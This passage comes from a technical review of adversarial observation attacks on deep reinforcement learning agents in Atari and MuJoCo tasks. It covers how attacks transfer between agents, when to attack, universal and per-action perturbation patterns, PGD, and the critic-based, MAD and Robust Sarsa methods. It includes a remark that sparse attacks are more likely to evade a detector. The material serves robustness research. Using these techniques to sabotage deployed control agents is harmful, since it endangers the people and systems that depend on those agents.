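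Directions also transferred between variants of the victim agent. In Pong, a direction from one variant of double DQN had an impact of 1.0 on all four variants tested, and directions from another game had an impact of at least 0.97. Korkmaz also tested directions from vanilla agents on agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' method to resist perturbations. When both agents played the same game, the impact was 0.40 on RoadRunner, 0.76 on BankHeist and 1.0 on Pong. However, her budget is an ℓ2 length set by the noise test, while the training is designed for perturbations within a small ℓ∞ limit, so these results don't show that the protection fails within that limit.

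Korkmaz attributes the pattern to non-robust features, which are details of the input that help in choosing an action but that a tiny change can reverse. Researchers had already proposed that image datasets contain such features and that any network trained on these datasets tends to learn them. If games contain them too, two agents can learn the same features from different episodes, which would account for the transfer that Huang and colleagues found. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) further concludes from Korkmaz's results that the policies have learned "an underlying approximately linear structure".

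The evidence for a fault in the games themselves is incomplete. All of Korkmaz's agents are variants of DQN that receive Atari screens in much the same form, so a weakness common to such networks would also produce directions that work across games. To separate the two explanations, one would have to repeat the test with quite different networks and with agents trained by algorithms such as A3C or TRPO.

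More recent experiments on other kinds of agents also found that perturbations transfer, though how well they do so varies widely. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark, tests agents of the Dreamer family, which learn a predictive model of their environment as well as a policy, on moving a simulated arm to a target. Perturbations computed on one variant, Dreamer-InfoNCE, left the other agents short of the maximum possible score by an average of about 76% of that maximum, compared with about 55% for perturbations computed on the original Dreamer. These shortfalls include any points the agents would have missed without an attack. Perturbations aimed at the agent's value estimates or at the spread of its action probabilities transferred better than those aimed at its predictive model.

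*How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tests robot policies that learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. On a simple lifting task, where most of the policies succeeded more than 90% of the time, attacks transferred from one policy to another caused relatively small drops in success rate. Policies with the same task and type of image encoder did not necessarily share weak points, even though one might expect perturbations to transfer more easily between policies that don't gather their own data.

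### The ranking of training algorithms

Huang and colleagues found that DQN agents were more vulnerable than those trained with TRPO or A3C, but gave no reason for the difference. It was clearest for ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

The way the agents choose actions may partly explain this. A DQN agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, so its behaviour switches completely as soon as a perturbation raises another action's Q-value above that one. A TRPO or A3C agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so a perturbation that lowers an action's probability from 0.35 to 0.33 barely changes its behaviour. But this can't explain everything, because switching between actions with nearly equal Q-values loses little reward if the estimates are right.

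The comparison also has other limitations. Only the attacks on DQN needed the extra softmax step. The amount of training may also differ, because TRPO and A3C agents each trained for 200 million steps, while Huang and colleagues say DQN trained for two days but don't give a step count. Since they kept at most three agents per combination, one unusual policy could shift the result for a game.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) came closest to an independent check in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They attacked DQN and A3C agents on five games (Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command) with Carlini and Wagner's method instead of FGSM, and varied the share of timesteps they attacked. DQN was again more vulnerable in most games. The exception was Pong, the game researchers in this field have used most and one of the three where Huang and colleagues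 had found DQN especially weak.

Lin and colleagues suggested that stronger agents may be more robust, since A3C usually plays Atari games better than DQN. Their comparison makes this hard to judge. They treat a higher score under attack as a sign of robustness, but an agent that starts with a higher score can lose the same proportion of it and still finish ahead. They also gave each algorithm the network from its original paper, so the difference in architecture could have affected the results.

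A later comparison counts against their suggestion. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (2024) tested publicly available Atari agents trained with PPO and with A2C, a relative of A3C, and introduced FGSM perturbations halfway through the test. The PPO agents scored higher in every game without the attack. Under attack they generally did no better than the A2C agents, and often worse, so the perturbations generally hurt the stronger agents more.

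*RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark covering several algorithms and tasks, shows that ranking algorithms by how much they degrade under attack can be misleading. On a simulated moon landing, DQN clearly degraded, while PPO often appeared to improve because the agent had hardly learned the task and small perturbations sometimes acted as helpful noise. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding their weak policies. On a highway task in *RoAd-RL*, FGSM reduced DQN's performance by only a few percent, so DQN is not fragile on every task.

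A robustness ranking also depends on the attack used to measure it. FGSM takes one gradient step, and an agent can do well against it because the gradient is a poor guide to the harmful perturbations nearby. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) found this in image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. They resisted attacks that used their own gradients, but perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers reduced their accuracy to about 8%.

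Huang and colleagues' results don't show this warning sign, since their white-box attacks generally did more damage than transferred ones. Useless gradients therefore probably did not protect the TRPO and A3C agents altogether. But FGSM could still fall further short of the best possible attack on one algorithm than on another, and this alone could produce a ranking of the algorithms.

Testing an agent against only one attack can make it look robust when it isn't. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* compares several attacks on undefended agents in recent MuJoCo tests. With an attack budget of 0.05, the two-legged walker's average return fell from 4,662 without an attack to 4,584 under a critic-based attack and 336 under the strongest attack tested.

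The main result of 2017, that small perturbations can ruin an unprotected agent's score, has held up with other algorithms, other tasks and stronger attacks. The ranking of training algorithms by robustness has much weaker support. DQN did worse than A3C in most of the games in the two early studies, but no ranking holds reliably across tasks and attacks.

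## How wrong actions add up over an episode

An attacker perturbs observations to lower the agent's return, but the number of actions changed poorly predicts how far the return falls. A Pong agent can make hundreds of wrong moves without losing a point if the ball is far away each time, yet lose a point through a few wrong moves as the ball arrives. Lin and colleagues call perturbing the observation at every timestep the uniform attack. This attack perturbs every decisive step, but most of its perturbations can fall on steps where they have little effect.

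### What one wrong action costs

Let V(s) be the return the agent can expect from state s onward if nobody perturbs its observations again. Q(s, a) is the same expectation if the agent first takes action a. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a) is then the price of taking a in s. Without discounting, these prices add up to exactly the return that the attack destroys:

$$V(s_1) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

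Both expectations are averages over attacked episodes that start in s₁. The equation follows from the definition of Q(s_t, a_t) as the expected value of r_t + V(s_{t+1}). Each term subtracts V(s_{t+1}) and the next term adds it back, so only V(s₁) and the rewards remain. V and Q are the true expected returns, which may differ from the network's estimates.

For most of a rally in Pong, a wrong action has almost no effect on the reward because the paddle has time to move back. Lin and colleagues show this with two moments from one game. At step 25, the ball is far from the paddle, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward. At step 84, the ball is about to arrive, and a perturbation of similar size changes the agent's action from "up" to "down", so the agent misses.

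Changing the agent's action can even increase its return if its usual action is a mistake, so perturbing more steps with a given method doesn't always do more damage.

### Errors that build on each other

The states in the formula are the ones the agent reaches under attack, and they can differ a lot from those it normally visits. A wrong action early on may lead to a state where later mistakes reduce the return more. It may also lead to a state the agent rarely met in training, because the agent learned mostly from situations its own play produced. The agent may play badly there even without further perturbation, in which case V is low. The formula attributes that loss to the action that led to the state.

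The reward an agent loses to wrong actions depends heavily on whether it can recover from them. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, each worth one point, and the agent has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step. If it recovers at once and loses only that step's point, the expected loss is one point. If it never recovers and earns nothing from then on, as when a walking robot falls over, the expected loss is about 368 points.

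Small errors can also build up without any single bad decision. In a physical control system, pushes timed to match the system's natural oscillation add up, an effect called resonance. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) computes sequences of perturbations against a neural network controller and finds that they can excite resonance. Random perturbations usually failed to do so, even in extensive simulation. The damage in this case depends on how the perturbations combine over time, which an attack that treats every observation separately doesn't take into account.

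### Choosing when to attack

Lin and colleagues raised two objections to the uniform attack. It ignores the correlation between successive observations, because it computes each perturbation independently of the others. It is also easier to detect, since every perturbed observation is another chance for someone to notice. They therefore asked how an attacker should spend a limited number of perturbations, and wrote the question as an optimisation problem:

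$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(s_1+b_1\delta_1,\;\dots,\;s_L+b_L\delta_L) \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_t\in\{0,1\},\;\; \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

R₁ is the expected return from the first step, and L is the length of the episode. The attacker adds the perturbation δ_t to the agent's observation when b_t is 1 and leaves the observation unchanged when b_t is 0. Γ is the number of steps the attacker may perturb, which is meant to be much smaller than L.

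An episode of L steps has 2^L possible choices of which steps to perturb, or about 10^301 for 1,000 steps, so an attacker can't find the best choice by trying them all. The attacker also can't list the observations in advance and pick the best ones to perturb, because later observations depend on earlier perturbations.

Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead. For an agent that outputs action probabilities, they defined a preference function,

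$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and attacked whenever c(s) reached a threshold β. The idea is that a trained agent has a strong preference when the choice matters and spreads its probability evenly when it doesn't. For DQN, they first turned the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1. Three actions with Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90 give c ≈ 0.03, while Q-values of 0.90, 0.10 and −0.60 give c ≈ 0.46. With β = 0.3, the attacker would leave the first state alone and attack in the second. A threshold of 0 gives the uniform attack.

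They computed the perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's optimiser, targeting the action the agent ranked lowest. This target goes further than Huang and colleagues' loss, which only pushes the agent away from its top-ranked action. The optimiser stopped once the largest pixel change was below ε = 0.007, a little under two steps on the 256-level brightness scale.

Lin and colleagues varied β to measure the agents' reward at different attack rates on their five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the timesteps lowered the reward as much as attacking all of them. The share of decisive steps could be well below 25%, however, because the threshold selects steps by the agent's confidence, which only roughly indicates how much reward a mistake would lose. For example, an agent may put nearly all its probability on one of Pong's two "up" actions when the other would do just as well, or when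 no action matters.

The rule reduces the number of perturbed observations, but it still evaluates each state separately and doesn't account for where a wrong action would lead. Lin and colleagues addressed this with a different attack, which plans a series of actions to steer the agent to a chosen state.

Later attacks needed even fewer steps. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a "critical point attack" that perturbs only one or two steps in an episode. This attack relies on knowledge of the particular task, so the paper also describes a version that learns when to attack. A second agent, the antagonist, takes each state as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1 and a wrong action. If the number is above 0.5, the attacker perturbs the observation to produce that action. One or two steps can be enough only where the agent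 can't undo the damage.

Some moments are decisive in tasks other than games too. The attack in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates its perturbations on vulnerable states, such as critical leg positions of a four-legged robot. It lowered the reward and caused falls more effectively than two general-purpose gradient attacks, most clearly at the larger budgets.

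### Spacing, reuse and the value estimate

Kos and Song independently studied attack timing, using one A3C agent on Pong and FGSM at ε = 0.001. Their experiments separate how often the attacker computes a perturbation from how often the agent sees one. In the uniform attack, both happen at every timestep.

Perturbing only every tenth frame and leaving the nine in between untouched did little harm. Reusing each perturbation in the frames between did as much harm as the full attack. Both versions need the same amount of computation, but with the second, the agent never sees a clean frame.

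A likely reason is that a single wrong move in Pong doesn't put the paddle far enough out of place to miss the ball, and nine clean observations give the agent plenty of time to correct it. Reusing a perturbation works if the gradient changes slowly enough between frames that a perturbation a few frames old still pushes the agent away from its preferred action.

Kos and Song then used the agent's own critic to time the perturbations. They perturbed a frame only when the critic's estimate of future reward, computed from the original frame, was above 1.4, reasoning that the agent was then close to scoring. This attack was much more effective than perturbing every tenth frame, although it used about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with about 125.

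The guided attack may have done better because the critic's estimates identified the moments when perturbations mattered most, as Kos and Song intended. Its perturbations may also have helped by coming in bursts, since a high estimate probably lasts for several frames. The evenly spaced perturbations could never produce two wrong moves in a row. Bursts at random times would be a better comparison, but Kos and Song did not test them.

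The value estimate is also an imperfect signal. Once the ball has passed the opponent's paddle, the estimate should be high because the agent is certain to score, but no action makes any difference. Lin and colleagues' preference function should handle that case better, since the agent then has little reason to prefer one action over another.

### An episode of 1,000 steps

To see how these effects combine, suppose that 50 of an episode's 1,000 steps are decisive and that they come in 10 runs of five consecutive steps. Suppose also that a perturbation changes the action 80% of the time, and that wrong actions at the other 950 steps don't reduce the agent's reward.

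The table compares two kinds of game. In the unforgiving one, the agent loses a point for every wrong action at a decisive step, so it can lose up to 50 points. In the forgiving one, it loses a point only if it makes at least three errors in the same run of five decisive steps, so it can lose up to 10. The timed attack uses a signal that flags 45 of the 50 decisive steps but also 205 harmless ones.

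| Attack | Steps perturbed | Decisive steps among them | Expected loss, unforgiving game (of 50) | Expected loss, forgiving game (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 9.4 |
| Every tenth step | 100 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| A random quarter | 250 | 12.5 | 10 | 0.6 |
| A timed quarter | 250 | 45 | 36 | 8.6 |
| Decisive steps only | 50 | 50 | 40 | 9.4 |

In an example where only 5% of the steps matter, the uniform attack does as much damage as an attack with perfect timing, but 95% of its perturbations are wasted. The timed attack does about 90% of that damage with a quarter of the perturbations, even though most of the steps it selects don't matter. This is close to what Lin and colleagues measured.

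Spacing makes a bigger difference in the forgiving game. Attacking every tenth step never causes two errors in a row, so it doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Kos and Song found much the same on Pong. Attacking a random quarter of the steps rarely causes three errors in a row.

Perturbing more steps also raises the risk of detection. If a detector had a 1% chance of catching each perturbed observation, an attacker who perturbed all 1,000 steps would almost certainly be caught, while one who perturbed only the 50 decisive steps would escape about 60% of the time.

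### One pattern for the whole episode

If a perturbation still works nine frames later, an attacker might compute a single pattern in advance and add it to every frame. Researchers who study image classifiers call such a pattern a universal perturbation. In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) tried this in four Atari games on agents trained with DQN and with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN.

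They recorded one unattacked episode and computed the gradient of the loss at each step, as FGSM does, but only for the newest frame in the stack. They then added the gradients up and scaled the result to the budget:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\sum_i \nabla_{o_i} J_i\Big)$$

Here o_i is the newest frame at step i and J_i is the loss at that step. The ℓ2 version divides the sum by its length instead of taking its sign. Perturbing only the newest frame leaves the earlier frames in the agent's memory unchanged. It also helps keep the attack within its stated budget. Each frame appears in several successive stacks, so an attacker who perturbs the whole stack each time may perturb the same frame more than once and exceed that budget.

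The fixed pattern needed a larger budget than perturbations computed separately for each frame. When Hussenot and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every frame, ε = 0.2 on the 255-level brightness scale was generally enough to reduce an agent's score to that of random play. A fixed ℓ2 pattern needed about 1.5, although 1 was enough for Rainbow on Space Invaders. *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, a shorter account by Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, gives a figure of around 2 for DQN on that game. All of these changes are too small to see.

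Fixed ℓ∞ patterns, by contrast, were ineffective on Space Invaders. The averaging may partly explain this. At pixels where the gradient keeps changing direction, the sum is close to zero. The ℓ2 formula therefore barely changes those pixels, but the sign formula changes them by the full ε in a more or less arbitrary direction.

Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues nevertheless found fixed ℓ∞ patterns that worked very well on Pong, Breakout and Freeway. Their main method, UAP-S, starts from one recorded episode and keeps only the critical states. It identifies them with a variant of Lin and colleagues' preference function, which measures how much the softmaxed Q-values vary between actions. The attacker goes through these states one by one. If the current pattern doesn't change the agent's action in a state, the attacker finds the smallest addition that does, adds it to the pattern and clips the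 result to the budget. The search ends when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the states or after a maximum number of rounds.

UAP-S uses a separate pattern for each of the four frames in a stack. A variant, UAP-O, uses the same pattern for all four, so the attacker doesn't have to keep track of a frame's place in the stack. A third method, OSFW(U), takes the sign of the averaged gradients, much as Hussenot and colleagues did, but for the whole stack. The following table gives the results for DQN agents at ε = 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps. The times are for Pong, and the returns without an attack were 21 on Pong and 34 on Freeway.

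| Attack | Preparation | Time per observation | Return on Pong | Return on Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, new at every step | none | 1.3 ms | −21.0 | 0.0 |
| OSFW(U) | 5.3 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 0.5 |
| UAP-S | 36 s | 0.027 ms | −21.0 | 2.1 |
| UAP-O | 138 s | 0.027 ms | −19.8 | 4.0 |

A score of −21 on Pong means the agent lost every point. At this budget the fixed patterns did nearly as much damage as FGSM, and adding one took about a fiftieth as long. The attacks differed more at smaller budgets. FGSM was the most effective overall, and UAP-S was second in almost every case. Once ε reached 0.004, UAP-S cut the return by more than half in all nine combinations of game and training algorithm. The exception at ε = 0.01 was a PPO agent on Freeway, where some attacks did not reduce the return to zero.

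When the perturbation is computed matters as much as how long the computation takes. The original OSFW, on which OSFW(U) is based, computes its pattern from the first states of each new episode. This took more than five seconds, far longer than the gap between frames, so the attacker would have to freeze the game or let about 100 states pass before attacking. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* reports that preparing universal perturbations takes tens to thousands of forward and backward passes through the network, after which they need no further computation.

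These results don't fully explain why the ℓ∞ patterns of Hussenot and colleagues failed. OSFW(U) uses nearly the same formula, but it perturbs four frames instead of one, and the two groups tested different games. Atari may also be an easy case for fixed patterns, because its screens change little from moment to moment. When Tekgul and colleagues tried OSFW(U) on an image classifier with varied photographs, it changed the label in at most 30% of cases. The method they developed UAP-S from had achieved 78%.

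A fixed pattern can lower an agent's return more than one computed afresh at every step. FGSM was the stronger attack on a simulated humanoid, but on a two-legged walker UAP-S lowered the return more when ε was 0.12 or higher. This may be because a constant pattern tends to push the body the same way at every step, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Korkmaz's fixed directions had a similar effect in Atari games. Tekgul and colleagues did not test this explanation for the walker result, and UAP-S and FGSM both influenced the actions only indirectly, through the critic.

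The damage from a fixed pattern also depends on how much error the task tolerates. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* computed universal perturbations against robot policies trained on demonstrations. One was a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually refining random noise. On a simple lifting task, its success rate was 100% under random noise and 97% under the computed pattern. The rate fell from 99% to zero on a task that involves handling a can, and from 96% to 12% on a third task, called Square.

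### A small set of patterns

A single pattern can make an agent fail, but it gives the attacker little control over what the agent does. *CopyCAT* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2020) uses one pattern for each available action. Hussenot and colleagues collected 10,000 observations from the victim's play and optimised each pattern to make the corresponding action as likely as possible across all of them. During the game, the attacker runs a second policy to choose the action it wants from the victim, looks up the matching pattern and adds it to the newest frame.

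To test CopyCAT, the researchers made DQN agents imitate a Rainbow agent that scored higher on the same games, so a rise in the victim's score showed that the imitation was working. With ε at 0.04 or more, CopyCAT produced the intended action more than 99% of the time, and the DQN agents reached Rainbow's score. A version of FGSM that computed a new perturbation for each new frame produced the intended action at most about 75% of the time on Space Invaders, and the agents it attacked did not reach Rainbow's score on any of the three games tested.

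With some settings, CopyCAT produced the intended action 85% of the time, but the return never reached Rainbow's. In earlier experiments with a new perturbation for each frame, Hussenot and colleagues got the best returns only when more than 95% of the actions matched the intended ones. A few wrong actions in every hundred can therefore change the result if some of them fall at decisive moments, so a low rate of changed actions is not evidence that an agent is robust.

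### What the uniform attack is still for

The uniform attack perturbs the observation at every timestep, which is the highest possible frequency. The strongest attacker who can perturb every step does at least as much harm as the strongest one limited to fewer steps, because they can always choose a perturbation of zero. An agent that kept its return against the strongest every-step attack at a given ε would therefore keep it against any schedule at that ε. Keeping its return against FGSM at every step doesn't guarantee this, since other perturbations within the same budget may do more damage.

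Attacking every step also makes experiments easier to compare. A timed attack depends on a threshold, so a weak result may only reflect a poor choice of threshold. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024), which proposes a defence, accordingly tests agents in the SA-MDP setting with a perturbation at every step. The simple attack can also provide data for tuning a stronger one. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a white-box attacker may apply FGSM or random perturbations and record the resulting states, actions and rewards for this purpose.

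An attacker has a further reason to keep perturbing observations when the agent has a memory. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that combine each new observation with a running internal summary of earlier ones. This summary dilutes the effect of any single perturbed frame. *CIVA* also lists the computation needed to run PGD on every frame as a problem for the attacker, but its attacker still perturbs every observation from the start of the attack to the end of the episode.

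## Stronger ways to choose the perturbation

### Aiming at the worst action

Huang and colleagues' loss only pushes the agent away from its preferred action, so the agent may switch to one that is nearly as good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) argues that the attacker should instead raise the probability of the worst action, defined as the one with the lowest Q-value in the current state. This definition makes sense only if the agent has learned fairly accurate Q-values.

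Their loss is the cross-entropy between the policy's output and a distribution that puts all its weight on the worst action, a_w:

$$J_w(s+\delta) = -\log \pi(a_w \mid s+\delta)$$

The attacker now lowers the loss instead of raising it. For a policy that turns scores z into probabilities with a softmax, the direction in which the loss falls fastest is

$$-\nabla_s J_w = \sum_{a \ne a_w} \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(\nabla_s z_{a_w} - \nabla_s z_a\big)$$

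A step in this direction raises the worst action's score relative to all the others, with the most weight on the actions that are currently most probable. Lin and colleagues' timed attack had much the same goal.

A higher probability doesn't guarantee that the agent takes the worst action. A DQN agent switches to it only if its score overtakes all the others, and a small perturbation may leave the choice unchanged or bring a harmless action to the top. Pattanaik and colleagues therefore added a check. Their gradient attack on a double DQN agent works as follows:

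1. Compute the gradient of J_w at the true observation and scale it to an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Draw several random distances and move the observation by each of them against the gradient.
3. For each of these candidates, find the action the agent would choose and look up that action's Q-value in the true state.
4. Show the agent the candidate that leads to the lowest Q-value.

The paper also tests a "naive" attack that replaces the gradient with random noise but keeps the check. Another version follows the gradient downhill for the same number of steps and uses the final point without checking it.

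The test tasks were Cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Mountain Car, in which it drives a weak car out of a valley. The gradient attack with the check lowered the return most, followed by random noise with the check. Both did better than Huang and colleagues' method and the unchecked descent. An agent that estimated Q-values with smooth bell-shaped functions resisted all the attacks better than one that used a deep network.

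Random noise beat methods that use the gradient partly because the attacker tried many noise samples and kept the most harmful. These tasks also have very short observations, four numbers for Cart-pole and two for Mountain Car, so a modest number of samples covers the nearby observations well. Random search would be far less effective against an Atari agent with 28,224 inputs.

Pushing an agent toward its worst action can do less damage than pushing it away from its best one. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, compared the two objectives on DQN agents in seven Atari games, with very small ℓ∞ budgets. Pushing the agent away from its best action did more damage in six of them. On Pong it cut the score from 21 to −10, while pushing the agent toward the action with the lowest Q-value cut it only to 14. The exception was RoadRunner, where pushing the agent away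 from its best action left a score of 17,012 and pushing it toward the worst left 5,765. In the other six games, the worst action was probably often out of reach on such a small budget, so an attacker aiming for it may have achieved nothing at steps where an easier change would have done some harm.

### Several small steps instead of one

FGSM spends the whole budget on a single step, although the gradient may change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after each of several smaller steps. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step is

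$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[s-\varepsilon,\;s+\varepsilon]}\Big(s^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(s^k)\big)\Big)$$

The attacker starts at the true observation s, or at a random point within the budget, and moves every input by a small amount η in the direction that raises the loss. If this takes an input more than ε from its true value, the attacker clips it back to that limit. The attacker then computes the gradient at the new point and repeats these steps. With the worst-action loss, the attacker instead moves each input in the direction that lowers the loss.

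Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, so ten steps take about ten times as long as FGSM. Tekgul and Marchal measured 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM on a Pong DQN agent, so ten steps would take about 13 milliseconds, just within the 16 available between frames.

Zhang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD against vanilla DQN agents with ε = 1/255. The average score fell from 21 to −21 on Pong, from 34 to 0 on Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 on BankHeist. The Pong and Freeway agents ended with the lowest possible scores. These results don't show how much the extra steps contributed, because single-step FGSM also brought Pong agents to −21 in Tekgul and Marchal's experiments, though with an ε two and a half times as large.

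### Judging the action in the true state

For DDPG agents, whose actions are continuous, Pattanaik and colleagues used the critic and searched for an observation that lowers its estimate. Their gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_s Q(s,\pi(s)) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

The first part measures how the value would change if the agent were really in a different state. The second measures how it changes because the agent acts differently. An observation attack can't move the agent to a different state, so only the second part is relevant. Zhang and colleagues corrected this by keeping the true state s fixed inside the critic and changing only the observation that the policy receives:

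$$s^{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\Big(s^k - \eta\,\nabla_{s^k}\, Q\big(s,\pi(s^k)\big)\Big)$$

Proj brings the observation back inside the budget, as clipping does in PGD.

Suppose a car is driving beside a wall. The critic gives low values to positions near the wall, so the uncorrected gradient tends to shift the reported position toward it. The policy responds by steering away, which may do no harm. The corrected gradient tends to shift the reported position away from the wall, so the policy steers toward the wall.

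Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected attack worked better. The error in the original attack affected only the search direction, because Pattanaik and colleagues' final check already used the action's Q-value in the true state.

Even the corrected attack depends on a good critic. If the critic is inaccurate, or its estimates change sharply when the action changes slightly, its gradient gives poor directions. PPO and TRPO critics also estimate only V(s), the value of a state, rather than the value of an action. An attacker can look for an observation with a low V, but a low V only means that the critic's estimate for that situation is low, and the policy may still respond to it sensibly. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that don't use the victim's critic.

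### The MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that changes the agent's behaviour most. It measures the change by the KL divergence between the policy's output at the true observation and at the false one. In MuJoCo tasks, a PPO policy usually outputs a normal distribution over actions, with a mean μ that depends on the observation and a fixed covariance matrix Σ. The attacker then has to solve

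$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)$$

where B(s) is the set of observations within the budget. This is the squared change in the mean action, with more weight on the components that normally vary little.

Ordinary gradient steps can't start from the true observation, because the difference in actions is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is zero too. Zhang and colleagues used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which moves the search off this point by adding random noise to each gradient step. MAD needs the policy's weights but doesn't use information about rewards, so it doesn't distinguish harmful changes of action from harmless ones.

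The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack supplies that information by training a new critic for the finished agent:

1. Let the victim act without an attack, and record each state s, action a and reward r along with the next state s′ and next action a′.
2. Train a network Q on these records so that Q(s, a) comes close to r + γQ(s′, a′). This standard method for evaluating a fixed policy is called Sarsa, after the five recorded items.
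3. During the same training, penalise the network if a small change to the action causes a large change in its estimate.
4. Use the finished network in the corrected critic attack.

The training loss combines the second and third steps:

$$L = \sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2$$

Here B(a_i) is a small neighbourhood of the recorded action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the network might give a much lower value to an action that is almost as good as the recorded one. The attacker would then use the budget to induce a harmless action.

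The following table gives the average returns of Zhang and colleagues' vanilla PPO agents over 50 episodes. The critic attack here minimises V.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

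On the walker, the critic attack lowered the return by less than 1% and MAD by about 3%, but RS lowered it by 80%. The walker seems to tolerate large changes to its actions unless they are chosen to lower the return. On the humanoid, MAD did nearly as much damage as RS, so an attacker could do most of the damage just by changing the action. The slight rises in return under random noise and the critic attack are well within the variation between episodes.

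DDPG agents were vulnerable too. The most effective of the same five attacks cut the hopper's return from 3,302 to 606, and the return of an agent that balances an inverted pendulum from a perfect 1,000 to 92.

### Why a step-by-step attack is short-sighted

RS takes future reward into account, but it underestimates what an attacker can do with later perturbations. Its critic learns from unattacked play, so its estimate of an action's value assumes that the agent will see true observations from the next step on, even though the attacker will perturb later observations too.

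Suppose an agent can make two mistakes at a junction. The first reduces its score by three points, after which the agent is safe. The second reduces its score by only one point if the attack stops there, but it takes the agent onto a narrow ledge where another wrong action loses ten more. RS would induce the first mistake because its critic gives that action the lower value. An attacker who plans ahead would induce the second and then push the agent off the ledge, for a total loss of 11 points.

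Sun and colleagues call attacks of the first kind myopic. They sorted the existing step-by-step methods into four types and proved that each type can miss the most harmful attack. Searching more thoroughly within each step doesn't solve this problem, because the search still has the wrong objective.

### The best attacker of a fixed agent

The SA-MDP, the formal model that Zhang and colleagues built for observation attacks, gives the right objective. Let Ṽ(s) be the return the victim can expect from state s if the attacker makes the best possible choice at this step and every later one. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in it:

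$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big]$$

For each permitted observation ŝ, the attacker works out how likely the victim is to take each action. The true state s then determines the reward and the next state. The attacker adds the reward to the return that the victim could still earn from the next state under further attack, and picks the ŝ with the lowest total. RS uses the ordinary value for this future return instead of the value under attack.

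If there are few enough states to list, a computer can solve this equation. It starts with a value of zero for every state, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side for each state and uses the results as the new values. Zhang and colleagues proved that the values converge, and that the largest error is multiplied by at most γ each time.

The equation has the same form as the one for an agent looking for its best policy, so finding the best attacker is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, its action is the false observation it shows the victim, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The victim's weights are frozen, so the victim is part of the attacker's environment. A best attacker therefore always exists, and it never needs to choose at random.

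Zhang and colleagues illustrate the model with three states, S1, S2 and S3, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving takes the agent from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns one point for moving out of S1 or for staying in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one, and γ is 0.99. The table gives the expected return from each starting state.

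| Policy | Without attack | Under the best attack |
|---|---|---|
| Move in S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 100 from every state | 0 from every state |
| Choose at random, half and half | 50 from every state | 50 from every state |
| Always stay | 0 from S1, 100 from S2 and S3 | the same |
| Always move | about 33 to 34 from every state | the same |

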